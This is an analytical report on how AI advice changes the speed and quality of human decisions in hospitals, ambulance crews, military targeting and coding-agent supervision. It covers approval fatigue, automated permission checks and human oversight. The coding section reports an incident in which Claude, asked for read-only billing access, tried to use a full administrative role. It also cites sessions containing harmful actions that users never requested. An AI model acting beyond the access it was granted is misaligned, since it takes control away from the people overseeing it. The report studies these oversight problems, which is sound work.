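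### Deadlines and money at stake

Emergency staff have little time and a lot to lose, and these two pressures can have opposite effects. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. A correct answer earned 50 cents in every condition. In one condition, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In another, participants got the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

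People who could lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they were barely more accurate, if at all. With a time limit, participants averaged about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 without one, and their accuracy fell. They could have met most of the deadlines at their usual pace, so the timer made them hurry more than necessary.

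Haduong and Smith think the time limit made people rely more on the AI, and one participant said so. That can explain why people more often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. But people under the time limit who saw explanations with the advice also became less likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, as well as more willing to follow advice in general.

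The task was very hard for people, who typically get only 55% of such reviews right, and the researchers chose reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. A doctor who knows her work and has a more accurate AI might lose less by hurrying. The experiment tested the two pressures separately, so it can't show which would have the stronger effect in an emergency.

### Nurses with good and misleading advice

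Staff can make serious mistakes with AI even without added time pressure. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied how AI affects judgements about whether a hospital patient is getting dangerously worse. They described the study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Some cases came with the AI's prediction of an emergency, some with its notes on the patient's vital signs, some with both and some with neither.

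The researchers measured how much more concerned participants were about patients who had emergencies than about those who did not. With the AI's best predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With its most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse. A score 100% worse means that participants were equally concerned about both groups, and a score worse than that means they were more concerned about the patients who did not have emergencies.

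The AI harmed participants' decisions most in cases they handled easily without it. This suggests that nurses can't be relied on to catch AI mistakes that should be obvious to them. Adding the AI's notes to its prediction made little difference, although the notes gave participants something to check. Participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and the researchers found no sign that they were being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to it.

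These figures describe the AI at its best and worst, so the overall effect depends on how often each occurs. If every prediction were either very good or very misleading, with effects in the middle of the two ranges, about 64% would have to be good for the AI to help on average. Some real predictions fall between these extremes. Nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might be better at resisting bad advice. However, the researchers say years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistake.

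### What ambulance crews expect from AI

Ambulance crews work under time pressure, but most have little experience of using AI during a call. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians in June and July 2025 for *From 911 to Hospital*. The clinicians mostly used AI for training, paperwork and looking things up, and rarely while treating a patient.

Fifteen of them worried that AI would add to their mental load or interrupt their work. Four thought it might take too long to use in the field, especially if they had to verify its answers. Uncertainty about liability gives them good reason to check. Nine asked who would be liable if AI-supported care went wrong, and one paramedic expected to be held responsible if an AI told him to use the wrong protocol.

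Crews already put effort into checking unreliable information. Nineteen of the 25 said that details get distorted as they pass from the caller to the dispatcher to the ambulance. One clinician described arriving at calls for abdominal pain and finding patients in cardiac arrest. An AI that used the dispatcher's notes would start with the same errors, so a crew would still have to examine the patient.

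Crews have quick ways to settle disagreements. One clinician said that if your partner suddenly changes approach, you "get on board with the program and figure it out later". Partners can do this because they share training and know who is in charge, and under stress they fall back on protocols they have practised. Crews have no comparable way to settle a disagreement with an AI's recommendation unless the service decides in advance when they should follow it.

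Some of the uses clinicians suggested for AI would avoid most disagreements, such as recording when they gave each treatment, tracking the steps in a protocol and calculating drug doses. Other clinicians wanted help with diagnosis, where a conflicting opinion could slow them down. The interviews show what clinicians expect, but the researchers did not time any calls. Twelve of the 25 clinicians had only basic certification and averaged less than two and a half years' experience.

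### Fixed and movable deadlines

One explanation for these findings is that the effect of AI depends on whether the deadline can move. A deadline is fixed if the chance to decide disappears at a set time, as in some military decisions or when software gives a person 30 seconds to veto an action. It is movable if the person can take longer and accept the consequences of the delay. Under a fixed deadline, the person has to skip some checks, and errors may rise. If the deadline can move, the person can finish checking, but the decision takes longer.

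The evidence on the effects of fixed deadlines is fairly good. A time limit made the people judging hotel reviews less accurate, and did the same to the pathology staff when they worked without AI. With AI, the pathology staff's errors increased less, and the increase was small enough that it could have been chance. AI can therefore make up for some of the checking that people skip, if it is usually right.

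The alien experiment complicates the distinction, because people hurried under a movable deadline, knowing they could continue after the 60-second timer turned red. A deadline can evidently change behaviour without being enforced, so managers who display a target time for each case may get less checking than they intended.

The evidence that movable deadlines lengthen decisions is weaker. People who could lose money took longer when they had no time limit, which fits the explanation. At Urbanside, a chest radiologist put a case aside while she waited for an AI result that would not load. But alerts did not slow down the Copenhagen dispatchers, who could take as long as they needed. They asked their questions with or without an alert, so the AI added no new check. In Houston, doctors could still check the scan, and treatment started sooner because the alert had removed a wait.

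Movable deadlines therefore lead to longer decisions only if the AI adds more checking time than it saves in waiting. The extra checks delay the patient's care if people must finish them before anyone can start the next step, but they may add no delay if others can prepare in the meantime. None of these studies gave people the same task with both a fixed and a movable deadline while measuring the whole decision cycle. Such an experiment would test the explanation most directly.

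Most emergencies lie between the two kinds of deadline, because a dispatcher can keep asking questions, but each second may reduce the patient's chance of survival. This favours taking easily reversed steps early. After an alert, a dispatch service could automatically send the nearest ambulance while the dispatcher kept questioning the caller. The dispatcher could call it back if the patient was breathing normally. She would be on the loop for the ambulance and in the loop for the CPR instructions. False alerts would keep ambulances from other patients for a few minutes, so the service would need to test whether the earlier start saved more lives than the wasted journeys lost.

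## A simulated blockade of Taiwan and military decisions made with AI

A missile strike can't be reversed, but armed forces still want to decide quickly because an enemy who acts first may leave them with worse choices. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, concluded from a simulated crisis that AI could slow down a president's advisers. The US Air Force reports that AI produces battle plans in seconds, while its own staff need a quarter of an hour. The two findings are compatible because they concern different people doing different parts of a decision.

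### Why AI could slow down a president's advisers

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise in which China had blockaded Taiwan. Chivvis and Kavanagh brought together experts on technology and on the region to discuss how AI would affect the National Security Council, where the US president meets the secretaries of state and defense and the country's top military officer.

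During the exercise, the organisers offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about it. They needed to understand why it recommended an action before they could have any confidence in it, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room.

Chivvis and Kavanagh give other reasons to expect delay. AI sorts information quickly but also produces more of it, and someone has to check that the new material is genuine, weigh it and combine it with the rest. AI also makes it easier to fake evidence. The experts considered a false video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to work out whether it was real while Congress and the public demanded a tougher response, and those demands might continue even after someone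 exposed the fake.

AI could also shift power between government departments. The richest department is likely to build the best system, and that department's assumptions will influence what the system recommends. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect this to favour the Defense Department. They don't discuss speed here, but this influence could easily lead to disputes that delay decisions. For instance, if the State Department distrusted a Pentagon system, it might ask for a second analysis before agreeing to anything.

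A slower decision could be a better one, because an AI assistant might produce options nobody had considered or arguments against the plan everyone preferred. That would help counter groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on one view too early. But advisers who trusted the AI too much might all settle on its view, and they would then probably decide quickly. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a junior analyst might hesitate to contradict it. The exercise therefore supports a prediction of delay only for advisers who doubt the AI enough to question it.

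The experts also found China's intentions harder to read when they had intelligence that Beijing had taken people out of its decision loop. A government might do this, and let it be known, to show that it was committed to escalating. If a Chinese ship then fired, US officials would not know whether a person had ordered the shot, an AI had chosen to fire or the software had failed. Chivvis and Kavanagh think officials would tend to assume the act was intentional. They cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the enemy's weapon used AI than when only a human operator was involved.

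These findings all come from structured expert judgement. Chivvis and Kavanagh don't say how many experts took part, and they didn't time any decisions. The assistant was also new to the experts. Chivvis and Kavanagh say that training and earlier experience could determine whether AI helps, so advisers who had used the same system for two years might ask far fewer questions. The exercise is good evidence of what well-informed people would want to know, but not of how long the answers would take.

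### The case for faster decisions

Military writers often describe decisions using the US strategist John Boyd's OODA loop, a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. In the blockade, a satellite might photograph a group of ships (observe), and analysts would work out which of them were enforcing the blockade (orient). A commander would choose whether to send an escort (decide), and the escort would sail (act). China would respond, and the cycle would start again. A side that completes the cycle faster can act before the other has finished reacting to its last move.

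AI could shorten each step by searching the photographs in seconds, comparing them with earlier ones and listing possible responses. But the whole cycle gets shorter only if people don't spend the time saved at one step on extra work at another, so timing only some of the steps doesn't show whether the whole cycle is faster.

The best official figures come from three US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software teams had about two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat.

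| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI | What the times cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (April) | Decide which actions towards a target, or someone needing rescue, are possible, permitted and desirable | Time not published | Average decision time fell to about a seventh | People deciding with AI, for this task only |
| DASH 2 (July) | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Generating options |
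| DASH 3 (September) | Draw up plans involving air, sea, space and cyber forces | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options workable | Under a minute, with 97% workable for the best tool | Generating options |

DASH 1 comes closest to timing a shared decision. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers first worked through a combat scenario without AI and then worked through similar ones with the new tools. They always used the AI second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it probably wouldn't produce a seven-fold one. The machines made about as many errors as the people did.

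In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The release says the software was as accurate as people. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as planning to use infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather, an example given in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Claude expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans and make the decision.

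Checking could use up much of the time saved. The AI produced its ten options almost 16 minutes sooner than people produced three. An officer who checks all ten loses that lead if she spends more than 95 seconds on each. If she checks only three, she can spend over five minutes on each and still finish before people have produced theirs. Checking all 300 solutions to one problem at 95 seconds each would take nearly eight hours, so she would need something to choose a few for her. This comparison slightly understates the AI's time advantage, because people's plans need checking too.

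The DASH 3 result looks even better for AI, since the best tool was faster and more often right. However, the figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* compare the best of several tools (the 97%) with the people in general (the 48%). Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the experiment, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. People had to absorb about 20 pages of documents, and often forgot or misremembered them. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the documents so that its software could use them, and the one-minute figure presumably excludes that work.

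Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take just over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save 7% of that time. To save much more, the Air Force would have to speed up the other steps too. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH experiment and says that AI can significantly speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, but gives no times.

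### The Maven targeting system

The US military already uses AI for more of these steps in the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven manages lists of targets, helps to plan operations, detects objects in images and includes generative AI. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* reported that every US combatant command was using it and that the Pentagon planned to give it permanent funding. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told DefenseScoop (2026) that staff could now identify a target, develop a course of action and carry it out in one system. Using one system could save time even if the AI gave no advice, because staff would no longer have to copy information between programs.

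CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. These staffing figures don't show how long a target takes to get through the process.

CSET also examined the complete 72-hour cycle in which the US military plans its daily air missions. The timetable is decades old, and CSET thinks AI could shorten it. The main obstacle is access to data, which a faster model won't fix. Individual units keep much of the data in slides and in spreadsheets they designed themselves.

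### Options that a commander never sees

An AI that ranks targets can save a commander from looking through thousands of them. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* that it may also make the decision for her. Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which the commander can see the alternatives. In the triage trap, the AI has already filtered out the other targets and shows her only one, so she can only approve or refuse it.

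The usual measures of over-reliance would not detect this problem, because no one can override the AI in favour of a target that never appeared on the screen. A commander might approve every recommendation for sound reasons and still miss a better option.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring hotel cameras for an opponent, who left by a side door in a simple disguise with his head down. The AI dropped that camera below others where it was more confident of a match. The team found him only because an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert warns that real enemies can learn what a system ignores and use that to hide.

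Human staff also filter options, so no commander sees all of them. Showing that AI makes this problem worse would require comparing the good options that staff leave out with those that AI leaves out. Talbert gives examples but doesn't make that comparison. AI also doesn't always narrow the choice, since the DASH tools produced more options than people did. But an officer who receives 300 options will want software to rank them, and the ranking will again filter which options the officer considers.

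Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He also proposes that one person should find a target and another authorise the strike, after giving a one-sentence reason for it. The AI's confidence score would stay hidden until an analyst had recorded a judgement, though the analyst would still see the AI's recommendation, which might sway them. Talbert admits that these measures take time and staff, and that people under pressure may find ways round them. He would relax some of them in missile defence, where seconds count, and keep them for planned strikes that could escalate a war.

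### Control through orders instead of approvals

Approving each action separately may become impossible as AI does more. Paul Scharre argues in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that people will be unable to supervise everything and will have to trust the system. He describes how that trust failed in 2003, when US Patriot air defence batteries with people in the loop shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because the operators did not understand how the system worked. After the second incident, the military effectively stopped using the Patriot for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

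*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving human control from individual actions to the orders that govern them. Many writers on military AI call for "meaningful human control", in which a person oversees what a system does and can step in. Hepworth and colleagues object that such oversight requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that made the system worth having. They want to extend *mission command* instead, a practice in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to do the job.

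In their fictional example, helicopters can't reach a badly wounded soldier, so the commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. Its AI offers three routes: a fast, exposed one, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the second, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. Later a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but there is no signal, so it takes the detour. The commander gets the message while the vehicle is on the detour and approves.

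This arrangement moves the human work to the start of the mission. The commander spends time comparing routes and setting limits so that the vehicle doesn't have to keep stopping for approval. The commander is on the loop for most of the journey, but out of the loop while the signal is down.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as an example of mission command working well, but their story is a favourable case. If enemy troops had moved onto the new route, the commander might have refused the detour but would have had no way to stop the vehicle. The order covered when to report but not what to do if nobody answered. An organisation that adopted this approach would have to settle such cases in advance and test whether the software followed the order as its commander meant it. Hepworth and colleagues did neither, since their aim was to explain the concept. They also accept that mutual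 trust, one of the foundations of mission command, doesn't apply to machines, although a commander can gain confidence in how a machine behaves.

### AI-supported targeting in the war with Iran

The US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent use of these systems. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was using AI to manage data. In a video on 11 March, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when (DefenseScoop). In April he repeated that people were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.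 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that senior officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons.

Cooper did not say which work now takes seconds or how long a person spends on each target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each one, because many people worked at once and had prepared some targets before the war.

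On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded in March to a New York Times report that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible and the targeting data out of date.

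What is publicly known about AI's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials. Those who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described a series of smaller mistakes. An order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets, information about the site had gaps, the Pentagon had cut the staff who protect civilians, and personnel had relied too much on AI. Three other outlets retell a Bloomberg investigation that appears to rest on the same interviews, so they don't provide independent confirmation, but they add details:

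- Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped to cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes, and that no one from the civilian protection teams reviewed the site.
- The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed it as a military facility.
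- Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Other press reports put more of the blame on people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that the Pentagon's targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed human error. Outsiders can't tell which accounts are right without the Pentagon's report, but all of them could be partly true. One group of staff may have bypassed warnings while another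 assumed that the software had dealt with any problems.

If the accounts of the preparation are accurate, some of the time saved may have come from skipping checks. A civilian protection team's review takes time, and someone comparing new satellite images with old ones might have noticed the school's separate entrance and football field. This would match the laboratory evidence that people check less under time pressure. It is an inference, because no published figures separate the time saved by using Maven from the time staff saved by skipping checks.

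The strike only partly fits Talbert's argument. The staff choosing targets apparently never saw the 2019 note, but this was because the databases were separate, and there is no public evidence that an AI ranking hid it. If CNN's sources are right, staff also had visible warnings and chose not to act on them. Control through orders could have helped if the orders had barred any target whose intelligence was more than, say, a year old, because software can enforce a rule like that. But the officials also attributed the time pressure to the order for an overwhelming assault. Under mission command, a bad order would do more harm because fewer people would review what followed from it.

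### A staff and a cabinet face different delays

Generating options can be most of a battle manager's work. Suppose she needs 19 minutes to draw up options and two to choose one. If AI generates the options in one minute and she spends five minutes checking them before she chooses, the total falls from 21 minutes to eight.

Suppose a staff takes the same 19 minutes to prepare options for the president's advisers, who then discuss them for six hours. AI saves the staff 18 minutes, less than 5% of the total. If the advisers spend an extra half hour asking how the system reached its recommendations, the decision takes 12 minutes longer than it would have without AI. These figures are invented, but they show how AI could speed up the staff's work and still delay the final decision.

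The blockade decisions differ from the DASH tasks in kind as well as length. A planner can calculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target, and the DASH evaluators could judge whether a plan was workable. Whether to risk a war over a blockade also depends on values, so it is closer to what Weber called substantive rationality. Even if every plan were workable, advisers who disagreed about whether to risk war would still have to debate it.

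The president's advisers can usually postpone a decision in a blockade, which may last for weeks, while a crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds to stop it. Taking an hour to find out that a video is fake, or that a ship fired because of a software fault, could prevent a war. But Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that delay could leave the US reacting to China's moves.

Each level can also put pressure on the other. A staff that sends up ten plans in the time it once took to prepare three gives the cabinet more to read, much as the company's analysts produced more reports than its executives could review. At Minab, according to the officials, an order from the Trump administration cut the time that Central Command's staff had to check their targets.

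## Software developers approving the actions of coding agents

Unlike a missile strike, most of a coding agent's actions can be undone. But an agent takes so many small steps that a developer who has to approve each one may stop reading them. Data from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, suggest that this happens often. A separate study of code review at one company, the stage where colleagues check the code, found that the reviewers couldn't keep up either.

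### How one request turns into dozens of approvals

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login page that rejects correct passwords. The agent is a language model connected to tools on her computer. It searches the project's files, reads a few, edits the code and runs a test. If the test fails, it revises the code and tests it again. Some commands could delete files or send data elsewhere, so the software may ask her permission before running each one.

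Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, or about 40 actions. A developer who ran five such sessions a day and had to approve every action would face about 200 prompts. Anthropic itself estimates dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

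If a developer spends five seconds on each of 200 approval prompts, she spends about 17 minutes in total. If she takes 30 seconds to work out what each command would do, the total is an hour and 40 minutes. Waiting can add even more time, because a single prompt that appears just as she leaves for lunch can hold the agent up for an hour.

### Trust, habit or a different way of supervising

Developers can avoid the prompts by turning on full auto-approval, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work that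 follows one instruction.)

Anthropic thinks that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This would explain why experienced users both auto-approve more and interrupt more, whereas growing trust alone would explain only the auto-approvals. However, a developer who reviews every action can refuse one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, so the figures don't show that experienced users supervise more closely overall.

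In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, the most common reason for stopping the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some people stopped it because they already had the help they needed. Many of these interruptions steer the work, and they are weak evidence of whether anyone would notice a dangerous command.

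Habit is harder to rule out. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer. One developer might do that because the agent has earned her trust and another because she is tired of clicking, but their records would look the same.

Anthropic also points out that the software started everyone on manual approval, so some of the shift may be people changing the settings to their preference. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which would require more interruptions. The heavy users were an unusual group, too. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably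 stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

### A test with a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfectly careful developer would approve 99%. Testing whether developers are paying attention requires showing them a command they should refuse.

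Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command from a coding agent, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research firm. The testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check that can block an action without asking anyone.

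| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point, a very small gain for the amount of clicking required.

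Testers also did worse later in their sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point, so some of the decline may come from which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

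A vendor published these figures to support a change to its own product. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans used the automated check by default instead of asking the user. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read the prompts carefully than a developer whose own files are at risk. But a developer absorbed in her own work might read them even less carefully. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

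Anthropic also does not report the share of safe commands that each check blocked in this experiment. A fair comparison needs that figure, because a check that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless.

It reports some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose between manual approval and the automated check, and people with risky projects may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The result is in the same direction as the experiment's, but it is weaker evidence that the automated check caused the difference.

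### Would better prompts work?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that approval prompts wear people out, but they blame the design of the software. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging each step as an expert, remembering the agent's plan and thinking about what could go wrong. The agent shows her a lot of detail and chooses how to present it. The researchers want agent developers to build in pauses at carefully chosen points and help users regain their grasp of what is happening. They also say employers should rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their skills in practice.

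Their position paper does not test these remedies, but it does expose a gap in Anthropic's experiment, which compared the automated check with ordinary prompts but not with better ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what a better prompt might contain: the outcome at stake, a question that the engineer can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation, and the reason the system can't decide by itself. It proposes judging such messages by whether engineers learn to ignore them. A prompt like that, shown three times a day, might do far better than 13.6%, but someone would need to test it.

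Mitchell and colleagues also raise a longer-term problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. Relying on the automated check can cause this problem as much as relying on the agent. A developer who hasn't looked closely at a command for six months may struggle to judge the rare one that reaches her.

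### Approving a plan instead of each action

A coding agent can describe its plan before it starts, and the developer can accept the plan or send it back. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.

In the login example, the agent might propose making every customer choose a new password. The developer can reject this without reading any code, because she knows it would annoy thousands of people. She needs very little metaknowledge to see that she is a better judge of this than the agent. When the agent asks to run an obscure command, however, she may lack the technical knowledge to judge the request, and the agent may well have it.

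People already divide the work roughly along these lines. Anthropic had a model read the transcripts of the 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

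Plans also take less time to check than individual actions. Approving 40 actions at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes and interrupts the developer 40 times. She could spend ten minutes reviewing one plan carefully and still finish sooner.

A high rejection rate doesn't show that people judge plans well, though. A developer may reject a sound plan because her request was vague or because she has just had a better idea, and she may also approve a bad plan. Anthropic planted a dangerous command but, as far as its article shows, no dangerous plan, so the 39% and the 13.6% can't be compared as measures of vigilance. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a flawed plan.

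The larger weakness is that an agent may not keep to its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check stopped it, but a plan that said "set up billing access" would have looked fine to a reviewer.

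A developer who approves plans still needs something to limit the actions that follow, at least where a mistake would be serious. Anthropic says its automated check does not eliminate risk, and it still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when these involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. An example is deleting rows from a live database, as opposed to overwriting a scratch file on the developer's own computer.

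Restricting approval to irreversible actions would remove most of the prompts. In its February report, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a developer whose agent took 200 actions a day would have to consider one or two of them. The estimate covers many kinds of work besides coding, and Claude classified the actions, so the true number for a particular team could be quite different, though still far below 200.

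Anthropic argues on similar grounds against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but Mitchell and colleagues, who have no product to defend in this case, are equally skeptical of approval prompts. The EU's AI Act does not generally require a person to approve every action.

It is less clear that the same approach suits other work, such as drafting contracts, where people can't test the result by running it. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. The figures it published to support the change came from coding, and its February report had warned that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before they release it.

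### More code than colleagues can review

Removing the prompts lets an agent finish more work, which somebody usually has to review. Developers submit a finished change as a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review it before it becomes part of the shared code. Anthropic says that business customers who use the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests. The check may not have caused the whole increase, because keener users may have been the first to turn it on.

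*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how growth in the number of pull requests affects review at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

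| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI may not account for all of that increase, and the study's main estimate of its effect is a more cautious 1.46 times. Whatever the cause, the load on each reviewer doubled, because the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

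The typical reviewer responded by approving more changes without comment. Her silent approvals roughly doubled, while she still commented on about three pull requests a month. This is what one would expect if reviewers were tired, but it doesn't prove approval fatigue, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it silently. The finding comes from researchers who were not selling a coding agent.

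People reviewed more code than before, even though the percentages fell. Total volume had tripled, so the 21% that received comments at the end amounted to about 1.7 times as many pull requests as the 39% at the start. The number that no person reviewed grew much faster, to roughly nine times its earlier level.

A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They received about 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The researchers suggest that reviewers were engaging more with this code. The code may also have been more complicated in ways that its length doesn't capture.

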